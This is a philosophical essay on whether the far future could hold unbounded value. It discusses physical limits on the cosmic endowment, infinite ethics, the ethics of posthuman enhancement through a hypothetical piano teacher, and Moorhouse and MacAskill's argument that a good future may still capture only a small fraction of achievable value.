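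In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom worries that important discoveries could run out. Someone can discover evolution only once, and there may not be many other discoveries as important. He expects life to be objectively most interesting around the time that people develop superintelligence. It might stay that way for a decade or so, then gradually become far less interesting than even the stagnant periods of human history. He sees something similar in individual lives, since a lecture is unlikely to be as new to a student as a toy xylophone was at the age of one. But the sophistication of what adults can understand may compensate for this. Bostrom also doubts that a life without further growth would be tedious, and compares it to a "living kaleidoscope" whose patterns keep changing although its rules stay the same.

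Ideas can also be new to a person long after the world has discovered them. A fifteen-year-old can be thrilled to understand evolution, even though Darwin published the idea in 1859. Each person has far more ideas left to learn than humanity has left to discover, so this kind of novelty should last much longer. But an AI that could put ideas directly into people's heads would threaten it. Another commenter on *Complex Novelty* argued that learning the slow way would then be a pretence, and that only ideas new to everyone would still be fun. People who wanted to keep the pleasure of working things out would have to refuse the AI's help, just as people who climb Everest choose not to take a helicopter.

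## Is there an upper limit to achievable value?

Even if there are endless worthwhile things to do, people have only so much matter and energy to do them with. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach for good. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the edge of the reachable region about 14.5 billion light years away, even at the speed of light. The observable universe extends about 46.5 billion light years, so roughly 97 percent of its volume is already out of reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that people could still affect. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

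The size of the endowment depends on how fast people can travel. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates how much matter a civilisation could reach at different speeds, and how much it would have if it stayed in one supercluster (a very large group of galaxies).

| How far the civilisation goes | Stars (kg) | All matter (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 2.7 × 10^45 | 3.3 × 10^47 |
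| Expanding at 50% of light speed | 5.2 × 10^48 | 6.3 × 10^50 |
| Expanding at 80% of light speed | 3.5 × 10^49 | 4.2 × 10^51 |
| Expanding at 99% of light speed | 1.9 × 10^50 | 2.3 × 10^52 |

Stars make up less than 1 percent of all matter, and dark matter about 85 percent. Nobody knows how to build anything out of dark matter, though a civilisation might be able to use it as fuel.

How much a civilisation would gain by spreading through the universe depends on what people value. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies too far apart for messages to pass between them. If the highest good were knowledge that everyone shared, a civilisation would gain little by spreading beyond its own supercluster. If happy lives are good wherever they are, it could use almost 70,000 times as much matter by spreading further.

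### Would it pay to wait?

Sandberg and his co-authors were trying to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. They suggest that advanced civilisations may be sleeping until the universe gets colder, because computing will then take less energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least this much:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. Empty space is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to around 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, and it will cool no further because the accelerating expansion of the universe produces faint radiation. A joule of energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues note that converting the Earth's mass into energy at that time would power more computation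 than converting the mass of the whole observable universe now.

A computer can calculate without erasing bits by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards. Calculating this way has no minimum energy requirement. But the computer still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory for reuse, so any civilisation with a finite supply of energy will eventually run out.

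The figure of 10^30 is a theoretical maximum, and the more practical designs in the same paper give much smaller gains. Computers give off heat, which keeps a civilisation warmer than the space around it. Below about 10^−8 kelvin, further cooling also stops reducing errors, because most of them come from quantum effects. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes about 300 million times less energy than it does today. But the civilisation would take about 6 × 10^44 years to use up its energy, and the protons in its computers may decay long before then. If it had to finish within 10^33 years, it would run at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin and gain a factor of about 400,000.

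The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a published comment that there is no need to wait. The formula gives the energy needed to get rid of a computer's disorder by releasing heat into empty space. But the universe today is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer can transfer its disorder to that matter instead, one bit for one bit, whatever the temperature of space. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that an ordered reservoir could be used to erase bits, but presumed that making one would take work unless somebody found one ready-made. The critics replied that there are already plenty of them. This is a strong objection to waiting, but it doesn't remove the limit, since the reachable universe can absorb only a finite amount of disorder.

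### From finite matter to finite value

Sandberg and Manheim begin with economic growth, which at 2 percent a year would make the world economy 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years. In that time people could reach only our galaxy and its neighbours. Suppose they instantly turned the whole mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10^40 human beings who needed no food or air, and each produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year. After 100,000 years they would have produced $4 × 10^51 worth of goods, an average return of only 0.08 percent a year on everything humanity could invest today.

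Growth would have to slow over longer periods too. The volume that people can reach at light speed grows with the cube of time, and growth at any constant percentage rate eventually overtakes that. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (Ord, 2024) makes the same point about any process that needs new matter or energy.

To show that total value has a maximum, Sandberg and Manheim need a further argument about information:

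1. People can reach only a finite amount of matter, and have a finite time to use it before it decays.
2. A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information. For the reachable universe, one standard formula gives about 8 × 10^121 bits.
3. That many bits can distinguish only a finite number of states, so there are finitely many different outcomes.
4. Anyone who can rank those outcomes must put at least one at the top, a finite number of steps above the worst.

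If its assumptions are true, the argument shows that achievable value has a maximum, but not how high that maximum is. The number of possible outcomes doesn't determine how much they differ in value. If only two outcomes were possible, the better one could still be a trillion times as good as the other.

People who think that Mozart strictly outranks Muzak may object that Mozart is worth infinitely more. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can express the same ranking if there is a limit to how much of each good can exist. Suppose nobody can have more than 9 hours each of Mozart, Haydn and Muzak. Give an hour of Muzak 1 point, an hour of Haydn 10 and an hour of Mozart 100. Nine hours each of Haydn and Muzak then come to 99 points, just less than one hour of Mozart. In general, if M is the largest possible amount of any good, the three weights can be 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)². (The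 formula in the paper has M² + 1 for the last weight, which is slightly too small. With M = 9 it gives an hour of Mozart only 82 points.)

These points give the right ranking for outcomes that are certain. If the strict ranking also applies to chances of those outcomes, no finite number of points for Mozart can represent it unless there is a smallest chance that counts. Sandberg and Manheim argue that there is one, because some chances are so small that no evidence the universe could contain would convince a rational person that the event had happened. They think it would be absurd to base a decision on such a chance. This is a sensible rule for making decisions, but it doesn't follow from the laws of physics.

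### What would have to be false

Value could be infinite if one or more of these assumptions failed:

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| People can reach only finite matter | Faster-than-light travel, or an end to accelerating expansion |
| They have only finite time to use it | Matter that never decays, in a universe that never stops cooling |
| Finite matter holds finite information | New physics that allows unlimited storage |
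| Only what people can cause counts | A decision theory on which choices also count for copies elsewhere |
| Values and probabilities are finite | Goods of infinite worth, or infinitely small chances that still matter |

Some of the physical assumptions would have to fail together to remove the upper limit. If the expansion stopped accelerating, people could go on reaching new galaxies, but they would still run out of time once matter decayed. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could compute forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. This works only if the temperature keeps falling, which accelerating expansion prevents.

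In a forum discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value*, one commenter suggested other ways that physics might allow infinite value. People might be able to influence whether new universes form, or our universe might be a simulation run in a larger world with different laws. Another commenter put the chance that physics allows infinities at more than 0.1 percent. Even a 0.1 percent chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, and so outweighs any finite good. Manheim, who wrote the paper with Sandberg, answered that it seems difficult to neglect the huge finite value we are nearly certain exists for the sake of such a small chance. Most people would probably agree, but he and Sandberg concede in the paper that any chance they are wrong leads to this problem.

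According to some leading theories in cosmology, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many exact copies of each of us. Sandberg and Manheim set those copies aside because we cannot causally affect them. But on some decision theories, people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons exactly as they do. The commenter who brought up new universes accepts such a theory, and concludes that even deciding whether to eat a sandwich has infinite consequences. The essay *On infinite ethics* also describes this as one of two ways people might do infinite things, the other being to cause them directly.

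It is hard to say what making an infinite world better would mean. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* presents the argument that if there is already an infinite quantity of happiness, no act of kindness can increase it. Bostrom argues in *Infinite Ethics* that a finite world, however large, doesn't have this problem, because what matters there is the absolute difference an act makes.

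The trouble comes partly from using a number system with only one positive infinity, so that infinity plus one is still infinity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes using the hyperreal numbers instead, which include infinitely many infinite numbers of different sizes. If H is an infinite hyperreal number, H + 1 is larger than H, and 2H is larger still. A kind act could therefore improve an infinite world by a finite amount. This makes it easier to reason about infinite value, but it isn't evidence that people can create infinite value.

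### How much value do more resources buy?

If value is finite, the next thing to ask is how quickly it grows as a civilisation gains resources. There are three main possibilities:

- **Linear:** the most value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources, so twice the resources allow twice the value.
- **Sublinear:** value grows more slowly than resources, so each doubling of resources less than doubles it, though it may have no upper limit.
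- **Bounded:** value can never pass some fixed amount, however many resources there are.

Suppose a civilisation goes from the resources of one star to those of 10^20 stars. That is a cautious figure for the cosmic endowment, since 20 billion galaxies averaging only 5 billion stars each would contain that many. The table shows how much the civilisation would gain from four goods, each worth 1 unit at the start. For the bounded good, the resources of R stars give a value of 100R / (R + 99).

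| How the good grows | Value with 1 star | Value with 10^20 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 10^20 |
| Sublinear, with the square root of resources | 1 | 10^10 |
| Sublinear, one more unit per doubling | 1 | about 67 |
| Bounded, with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | just under 100 |

Multiplying resources by 10^20 takes about 66 doublings, so the third good gains about 66 units. Although it has no ceiling, it ends up lower than the bounded good. To overtake it, the civilisation would need about 6 × 10^29 times its original resources, far more than 20 billion galaxies are likely to provide. When resources are finite, how fast a good grows can matter more than whether it has a ceiling.

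One reason to expect a bound comes from the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has infinite average winnings but few people would pay much to play. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) describes the proposal that there is a limit to how much anyone can value a prize, which would make the gamble's value finite. It also reports the objection that any such limit would differ greatly between people. Even if every person has a limit, a civilisation could still create more value by having more people.

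This helps with Yudkowsky's 2002 question of whether a linear increase in fun needs an exponential increase in computation. If it does, fun grows like the third good in the table. A mind with 10^20 times the computation would have 67 times the fun, which is a large improvement but tiny relative to the number of stars used. Waiting for a colder universe would also add little. Even a 10^30-fold gain in computation, which now looks very doubtful, would add only about 100 units of fun.

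Yudkowsky's answer was no, because the step from apes to humans seemed to add far more interesting problems than it made boring. He admitted he couldn't demonstrate this. His evidence is a single comparison between species, and it concerns how many problems a mind could enjoy, not how much they improve its life. The gap between a chimpanzee's life and a human's is surely large, but nobody has measured it in fun per unit of computation.

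The answer also depends on whether the computation goes to one mind or many. Suppose a mind with one star has one unit of fun and gains only one more each time its computation doubles. A single mind using all 10^20 stars would have 67 units, but 10^20 minds with one star each would have 10^20 units in total. If each mind had a million stars instead, its life would be about 21 times as good, but there would be a million times fewer minds, so the total would fall by a factor of almost 50,000. The need to double the computation for each extra unit would therefore limit how good any one life could become much more than it would limit the total. Whether we should maximise the total is an ethical question.

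### What the physical limit leaves open

Sandberg and Manheim conclude that the limits of physics allow value "far beyond that which humans currently imagine". The reachable universe has enough possible states to allow this. With 8 × 10^121 bits, the number of states has more than 10^121 digits. But as with random melodies, nearly all of them would be worthless noise, so their number doesn't show how good the best one is.

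Physics also doesn't determine which arrangement is best. For a low estimate of the galaxy's potential value, Sandberg and Manheim imagine converting it into plutonium, which would be worth about $1.5 × 10^49 at 2007 prices. They also imagine human workers using the same mass to produce more than 200 times as much value in 100,000 years. The difference comes entirely from what people would pay for, and a future full of either plutonium or workers would horrify most people. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that on a linear view, some arrangement must produce the most value for its resources, and the best future would repeat it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Both could obey the same physical laws and use energy equally well.

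Sandberg and colleagues ask whether there could be a "physics of value", with a limit on how much value a kilogram of matter can hold, like the known limits on how much information it can hold. Nobody has found such a limit. To find one, people would first have to agree on what has value.

Even if people agreed on hedonism, they would have to count suffering as well as pleasure. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, asked in the title of a 2012 blog post whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. If a joule could produce ten times as much suffering as pleasure, a civilisation that spent 90 percent of its energy on pleasure and 10 percent on suffering would do slightly more harm than good.

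Natural selection may have made pain more intense than pleasure in existing animals, because an injury can instantly end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as many. This reason wouldn't apply to minds designed from scratch. Erasing a bit takes the same minimum energy in a joyful mind as in a miserable one, but nobody knows how many bits each feeling takes. If joy and misery turned out to require equal energy, then according to hedonism the worst possible future would be as bad as the best one would be good.

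## Would so strange a future be good by our standards?

The best future that physics allows might contain goods that nobody alive today could recognise. But if no one can recognise something as good, it is hard to see what would make it good, or who it would be good for.

Suppose doctors offer Ruth, a 45-year-old piano teacher, two changes to her brain. One would let her sense electric fields, as sharks do. Muscles give off weak electric signals, so she might feel a pupil's hand tense up from across the room. The other would make her memory about a thousand times larger. She can have both changes in a single night, or in ten yearly steps that each double her memory and sharpen the new sense. The procedure is free and safe, but she has no idea what the new sense would feel like.

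Bostrom separates the question of whether posthuman lives would be good from whether it would be good for people like us to start living them. A dolphin may have an excellent life, but that doesn't mean Ruth would benefit from becoming one.

### Values nobody has met yet

Bostrom's answer to the puzzle relies on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) proposes that values are exactly the things people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. As Bostrom explains the theory, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't doesn't value smoking. Conditions are ideal when you are perfectly acquainted with a thing and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

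A person can be disposed to want something before she wants it. A sugar lump in the bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if someone dropped it in tea. In the same way, the electric sense could be a value for Ruth tonight, although she feels no wish for it, if she would want to want it once she knew it well. She found Bach dull at fourteen, but on this theory Bach was already a value for her. Bostrom concludes that people can look for posthuman values without giving up their current values or favouring posthumans over humans.

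This solves the puzzle, but Ruth can hardly become perfectly acquainted with an electric sense unless she has one, and that takes a different brain. If the woman with the new brain wants to want the sense, she may have discovered something Ruth was disposed to value all along, or the surgery may have given her a new desire. Surgery could presumably also make people love counting gravel, and we wouldn't conclude that gravel had been a value for them beforehand. To apply the theory, we would need to know which changes to a brain help a person become better acquainted with something and which only change what she wants.

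Lewis also says that a theory like his has to explain who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks what to say if people are disposed to respond differently. Such differences aren't a problem in Ruth's case, since the sense could be a value for her and not for her brother. They are more awkward for claims about the whole future, because there may be no future that everybody would want to want.

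Lewis admits that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had had different dispositions. One response is to judge futures by the dispositions people actually have now, so that a civilisation couldn't make a poor future good by altering everyone until they liked it.

Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that the theory captures what people ordinarily mean by value. Lewis had challenged critics to describe something specific that is a value even though we aren't disposed to value it, and she answers with a case from theology. A believer might think, for instance, that God prizes something that no human would care about. If that thought makes sense, being valuable and being what we would want to want are different ideas. She allows that Lewis's theory might still be worth adopting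 as a reform of the ordinary concept.

She also suggests that people may ask what is valuable because they want to work through the question. An oracle who simply gave them the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer on the first page of a thriller. If a superintelligence correctly told Ruth that she would value the electric sense, Ruth would still miss most of what she wanted from asking.

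### Openness to strange minds

Soares reaches a view much like Lewis's by thinking about aliens. He imagines meeting ant-people who would murder us and lay eggs in our corpses if a treaty didn't stop them. He would be charmed by them anyway, and he suspects that meeting aliens would make the future better, even though humans would control less of the universe. But if the ant-people were about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a weaker species in their own territory, Soares would bargain for the Fuzzies' lives, and he wouldn't agree to care about them less as a compromise.

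Someone indifferent between outcomes would have no reason to bargain. Soares calls his attitude cosmopolitan, and argues that it is a human value with definite content, including compassion, fairness and tolerance, which other minds may not share. A person who holds it can welcome a future full of beings very unlike herself and still think that a galaxy of paperclips would be a waste. If Ruth holds it, the strangeness of the electric sense might attract her, but she could still refuse an operation that left her staring blissfully at a wall.

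This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people must either cling to their present tastes or accept whatever comes. But Soares assumes that cosmopolitan values run deeper than conflicting ones such as xenophobia. Lewis might have disagreed. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) quotes Lewis's remark that an ethics covering just our own world is already "far too universalistic" and betrays "our particular affections". Lewis and Soares both trace value to human attitudes, but they seem to disagree about what those attitudes are. Soares takes people's fascination with stories about aliens as a fallible clue to what they would favour on reflection. The clue is weak, because people are also fascinated by stories about murder without being in favour of it.

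Moral realists think value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. On their view, some things are good whether or not anyone can see it, just as Jupiter had moons before anyone had a telescope. Parfit, for example, argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who would still be indifferent to it after thinking clearly. Realism makes it easy to believe in undiscovered kinds of value, but people might never care about them. Ruth's new life could be better than her old one, and she could still be indifferent to it however well she came to know it.

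Soares replies that a value system written in the heavens wouldn't give people a reason to follow it, any more than a pile of sand that happened to spell out goals in Morse code. This comparison doesn't refute realism, because a realist can answer that a moral truth, unlike a message in sand, is a truth about what people have reason to do. But it would be very hard to persuade Ruth to accept a supposed good that she completely understood and still didn't want.

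### What humans might lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks an offer like Ruth's could be bad for her even if the procedure works perfectly. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends species-relativism, the view that experiences that members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011). He also argues that radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond the present human maximum, would probably create beings who aren't human. The pleasures of posthuman life might then have no value for us.

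Bostrom expects posthumans to keep enjoying chess and quantum physics. Jamie Bronstein, reviewing Agar's *Humanity's End*, sides with Agar and points out that few humans get much joy from what chimpanzees like, such as picking lice out of each other's hair.

Agar defines a species by whether its members can and want to reproduce with each other, but this is a poor guide to what they value. If gene therapy left Ruth unable to have children with an unmodified man and changed nothing else, she would love the same people and the same music. Humans also share many pleasures with dogs. Bronstein suggests defining a species instead as a group that takes part in a common act of "social reproduction". This comes closer to what Agar needs, because people who no longer passed on any culture together might have little in common.

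Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, has a better argument. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains that Agar borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. A good chess player can win prize money, which is external to the game, but the satisfaction of planning an endgame is internal because it exists only in playing. On what Agar calls the objective ideal, greater ability never makes a person's life worse. On his anthropocentric ideal it sometimes does, because it can destroy internal goods. An extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, while an extra 500 might make it worse. Agar thinks people have to judge this case by case.

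One of his examples is a brain chip that plays chess as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. A player with the chip would miss out on Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over time. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers, much as Yudkowsky does, that people bored by our hardest problems would presumably find harder ones.

Ruth takes six weeks to learn a Bach fugue by heart, and she loves the sixth week. With the larger memory she would know it after one reading. Agar is right that this would be a loss, and that someone who counted only what her abilities produce would overlook it. But she would also gain new internal goods, such as hearing a performance against every other one she has heard. To show that she would be worse off overall, Agar would have to compare the value of those six weeks with goods that nobody can yet describe, and enthusiasts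 for enhancement would have to do the same to show that she would be better off.

In his letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom compares the chance to become posthuman with an infant's chance to grow up. Infants don't value adult pleasures, but growing up is still good for them. The comparison works well against species-relativism but is less convincing against the argument about internal goods, because an infant has no fugues, pupils or marriage to lose.

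### Choosing what you can't assess

L. A. Paul, another philosopher, raised a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People usually make a risky choice by judging how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. Paul argues that some experiences make this impossible, because they teach you something you could learn in no other way and change what you care about. Her best-known example is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it, but becoming vampires changed their tastes.

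Ruth would face both difficulties. Suppose she rates her present life at 60. Her life after the operation would rate only 40 by her present preferences, because she would lose patience with beginners, but 90 by the preferences she would have afterwards. Reports from a thousand satisfied patients wouldn't settle which rating she should use.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes taking a weighted average of the preferences a person has at different times. If Ruth's later preferences get a weight of w, her life after the operation rates:

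40 × (1 − w) + 90 × w = 40 + 50w

This is more than 60 when w is above 0.4, so she should accept if her later preferences get more than 40 percent of the weight. The method makes the disagreement precise, but it doesn't determine the right weight. It also assumes that 90 means the same thing to both versions of Ruth.

Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience because they want to discover who they would become. That would be a good reason for someone curious. But curiosity could also lead Ruth to try living without hearing, so choosing a change out of curiosity doesn't show that it's an improvement.

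The problem is less serious for the larger memory than for the new sense. Ruth already knows what it is like to remember her mother's voice and to forget a pupil's name, so she can partly judge what remembering more would be worth. People can also judge some experiences they haven't had, as when someone who has never broken a leg knows that they don't want to.

Agar's example, the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), shows why converts' testimony is suspect. Aliens take over people's minds but leave their memories intact. The victims no longer feel love or ambition, yet they say life is enormously better and try to convert everyone else. Penguin Random House's listing for *Truly Human Enhancement* includes a section on the "rational irreversibility" of some changes of this kind, which means roughly that a convert's new values would give no reason to go back.

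The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that American segregationists also saw racial integration as a radical threat to their fundamental values. A segregationist who changed his mind would have been glad he did and would not have wanted to change back. So we can't use irreversibility to tell brainwashing from moral progress. A better test is whether people can still criticise their new values, which the victims in the film can't do. If Ruth could explain afterwards why her old preferences had mattered and what she now thought was wrong with them, her approval would be much better evidence.

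### Would it still be you?

Even if the new life is excellent, the person living it may not be Ruth. Bostrom compares this to an old problem about heaven. If souls lose many of their bodily attributes before they enter, sceptics may doubt that the purified minds belong to the people who died.

Bostrom thinks gaining capacities threatens a person's identity much less than losing them, as happens with brain damage. Education can transform someone's intellectual life, yet nobody says the student has ceased to exist. As long as Ruth keeps her most important memories, feelings and activities, gaining an extra sense is unlikely to make her a different person.

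According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar doubts that normal human memory could sustain an identity for two hundred years, since we would have forgotten who we were at sixty. The reviewer calls this speculative and points out that enhancement might strengthen the links between memories. Ruth's operation would do something like that, so she would remember her first 45 years better than she would without it. But if she eventually filled the larger memory, those years would make up only about a thousandth of it, and would probably matter to her about as much as the year she was four does now.

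Bostrom adds that survival isn't all that matters. People might accept no longer counting as the same person if the parts of themselves they cared about flourished. They might also want future people to be posthuman because those people would have better lives. So although the identity objection and Williams's doubt about endless lives that change a person's character both give Ruth a reason to hesitate about becoming posthuman, neither gives her a reason to think that a world of people born posthuman would be bad.

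### Gifts and dignity

Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature, object to the aim itself. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes one of them, Leon Kass. Kass says that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. He wants people to respect the "special gift" of their own nature. He predicts that complete technical mastery of human nature would inevitably leave people like contented cows, without loves or longings.

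Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature is also a source of murder and racism. He notes that the people in *Brave New World*, one of Kass's examples, aren't posthuman, and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. He then distinguishes two meanings of dignity. One is the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect, which societies have extended to more and more people without taking it from others. The other is excellence of character, which people already have to very different degrees and posthumans might have more of.

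Bostrom is right that being natural doesn't make something good, and Kass gives little reason to think the bad outcome is inevitable. But a weaker form of Kass's fear is still plausible. People who could edit their own longings might well remove the painful ones, even those that help them, such as Ruth's dissatisfaction with her playing, which is part of what makes her good at it. Bostrom accepts that some changes to human nature would be debasing, so part of his disagreement with Kass is about how well people would choose.

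Michael Sandel argues in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that the drive to master our own nature makes it harder to appreciate that our abilities are gifts and not entirely our own doing. He is especially concerned about parents who design their children, because he thinks parents should be open to what they didn't choose. But Ruth is choosing only for herself, and someone can be grateful for her eyesight and still buy a telescope. Sandel might answer that if Ruth could buy any talent, she would start to see her pupils' slow progress as a defect. That would be a loss, but it could be small compared with the benefits.

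According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller has a related worry that extreme optimism about a posthuman future brings extreme pessimism about the present. Such optimism needn't have that effect, because Ruth's life can be very good and still fall far short of the best possible one. But the comparison could make people less satisfied with their lives, as people feel poorer when they get richer neighbours.

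### One night or ten years

Speed matters most for finding out whether the change is good. If Ruth changed overnight, she would have to judge everything at once with a mind she had never used before. If she changed in ten steps, she would have a faint electric sense and twice the memory after the first, and could ask whether she wanted more while still caring about much the same things. Bostrom says that careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable for learning which parts of ourselves we would be willing to give up. Ruth would never reach the perfect acquaintance that Lewis's theory requires, but gradual change would bring her closer to it while she still judged by much the same values.

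Small steps would help on Agar's view too. He accepts some moderate enhancements. If life gets better as ability increases up to a certain level and then gets worse, small steps could let her stop near that level, whereas a single large change might take her past it. On a moral realist view, the speed of change would not affect how good the final state was, only her chances of recognising it.

Going slowly also gives other people time to change too. In Bostrom's story about becoming posthuman, the person drops their old friends from the pub while their abilities are still within the human range. Bostrom says this person's life has improved by any reasonable criteria, though the friends might disagree. If Ruth's husband and pupils took the same yearly steps as she did, they could keep sharing jokes and music with her.

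But slow change has its own danger, because Ruth would judge each step by preferences that earlier steps had altered. Suppose that each year she takes a step that seems to her then to make her life 5 points better, but that makes it 2 points worse by the standards she has today. After ten years she has approved ten steps that each seemed an improvement, and her life is 20 points worse by today's standards. People slide into addictions and cults in much the same way. Parfit argued that what matters in survival can be preserved by a chain of overlapping memories and intentions. If he was right, gradual change may preserve everything that matters about identity and still leave her with a life she would have refused at the start.

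To guard against this, Ruth could write down her reasons before she starts, compare each result with them, and insist on being able to go back. It would also help to get the memory before the electric sense, so that she would remember exactly what life was like without the sense when she compared the two. Otherwise, her picture of her old life might fade first.

The order might even change what she ended up wanting. If she got the memory first, she might become so absorbed in books that she turned down the sense. If she got the sense first, she might spend her days in the sea among the sharks and never bother with the memory. Either way, she could be happy with her choice and able to defend it. Lewis's theory would favour one life only if Ruth, perfectly acquainted with both, would want to want it more.

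## How much of the achievable value would an ordinary good future capture?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a very good future could capture only a tiny fraction of the value that humanity could have achieved. Their example is a world they call common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or wherever else they like, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They belong to many different cultures and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

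### Measuring a future by gambles

To give "fraction" an exact meaning, they compare each future with a gamble. The good outcome of the gamble is a best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The bad outcome is extinction, with no morally valuable successor. They give the first a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. If a guaranteed future is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise, then:

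value of the future = p

Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of a best feasible future gives that utopia a value of 0.3. A future worth more than 0.9 is a eutopia, and one worth more than 0.5 is mostly great. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

These thresholds are harder to pass than they look. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. They add that "better" refers to what we should hope for, and that it might still be wrong to gamble with other people's lives. The distinction is fair, but it makes people's reactions hard to interpret. Someone who rejects the coin flip may be reacting to the horror of killing everyone, not judging how much better the best future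 would be.

"No Easy Eutopia" calls a moral view fussy if few futures come close to the best feasible one by that view's standards, and easygoing if many do. As a rough test, a view is fussy if it would count fewer than 1 percent of futures as mostly great, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The assumption about effort sets aside whether society would deliberately steer towards a near-best future.

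### What a happy world could get wrong

Common-sense utopia could have serious flaws that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. It might be too small, since adding more happy people elsewhere does nothing for those already alive. It might also have the wrong balance between the number of lives and their quality. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's well-being. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its well-being is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it falls below. Suppose a civilisation can use the same resources in two ways:

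| Population | Total view | Critical level of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives at well-being 100 | 100 billion | 80 billion |
| 100 billion lives at well-being 10 | 1,000 billion | −1,000 billion |

On the total view, a civilisation that chose the smaller population would lose 90 percent of the value it could have had, but on the critical-level view, the larger population is worse than having no people at all, even though everyone in it is glad to be alive.

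Digital minds could pose a similar dilemma. If people owned them as they own software, the minds might enjoy their lives and still be much worse off than they could have been. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, and switching one off might count as a death. But if every digital mind had a vote, minds that can be copied quickly would soon outnumber humans and control society. If distinctively human values matter most, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost.

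A civilisation could also design its inhabitants according to the wrong theory of well-being, or ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It could also be too impatient. If people gave each year 2 percent less weight than the year before, they would prefer one extra good year now to all the good years more than two centuries away put together, even if there were a billion of them.

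Nobody holds all the moral views behind these examples. A hedonist, for instance, would not object to ownership itself if the digital minds were blissful. Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw on different perspectives in their list of moral catastrophes in today's world, which includes widespread atheism, abortion, capitalism and the loss of species. Someone with settled moral views would therefore worry about fewer flaws. The full list matters more to someone who doesn't know which view is right, because a world that is excellent on one view may be nearly worthless on another.

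### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If so, a very low score on one factor makes the total value very low. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

In a simple version of the model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this the best feasible future here, although their own definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. The choice affects whether the model passes their 1 percent test for fussiness, because about 1.6 percent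 of futures reach half of 0.48, but only 0.6 percent reach half of 0.64.

The results depend much more on how the factors combine:

| How the five factors combine | Mostly great, if the best is the 99.9th percentile | Mostly great, if the best is the 99.99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and multiplied | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| The same, but no factor can fall below 0.5 | 14% | 8% |
| Perfectly correlated and multiplied | 13% | 13% |
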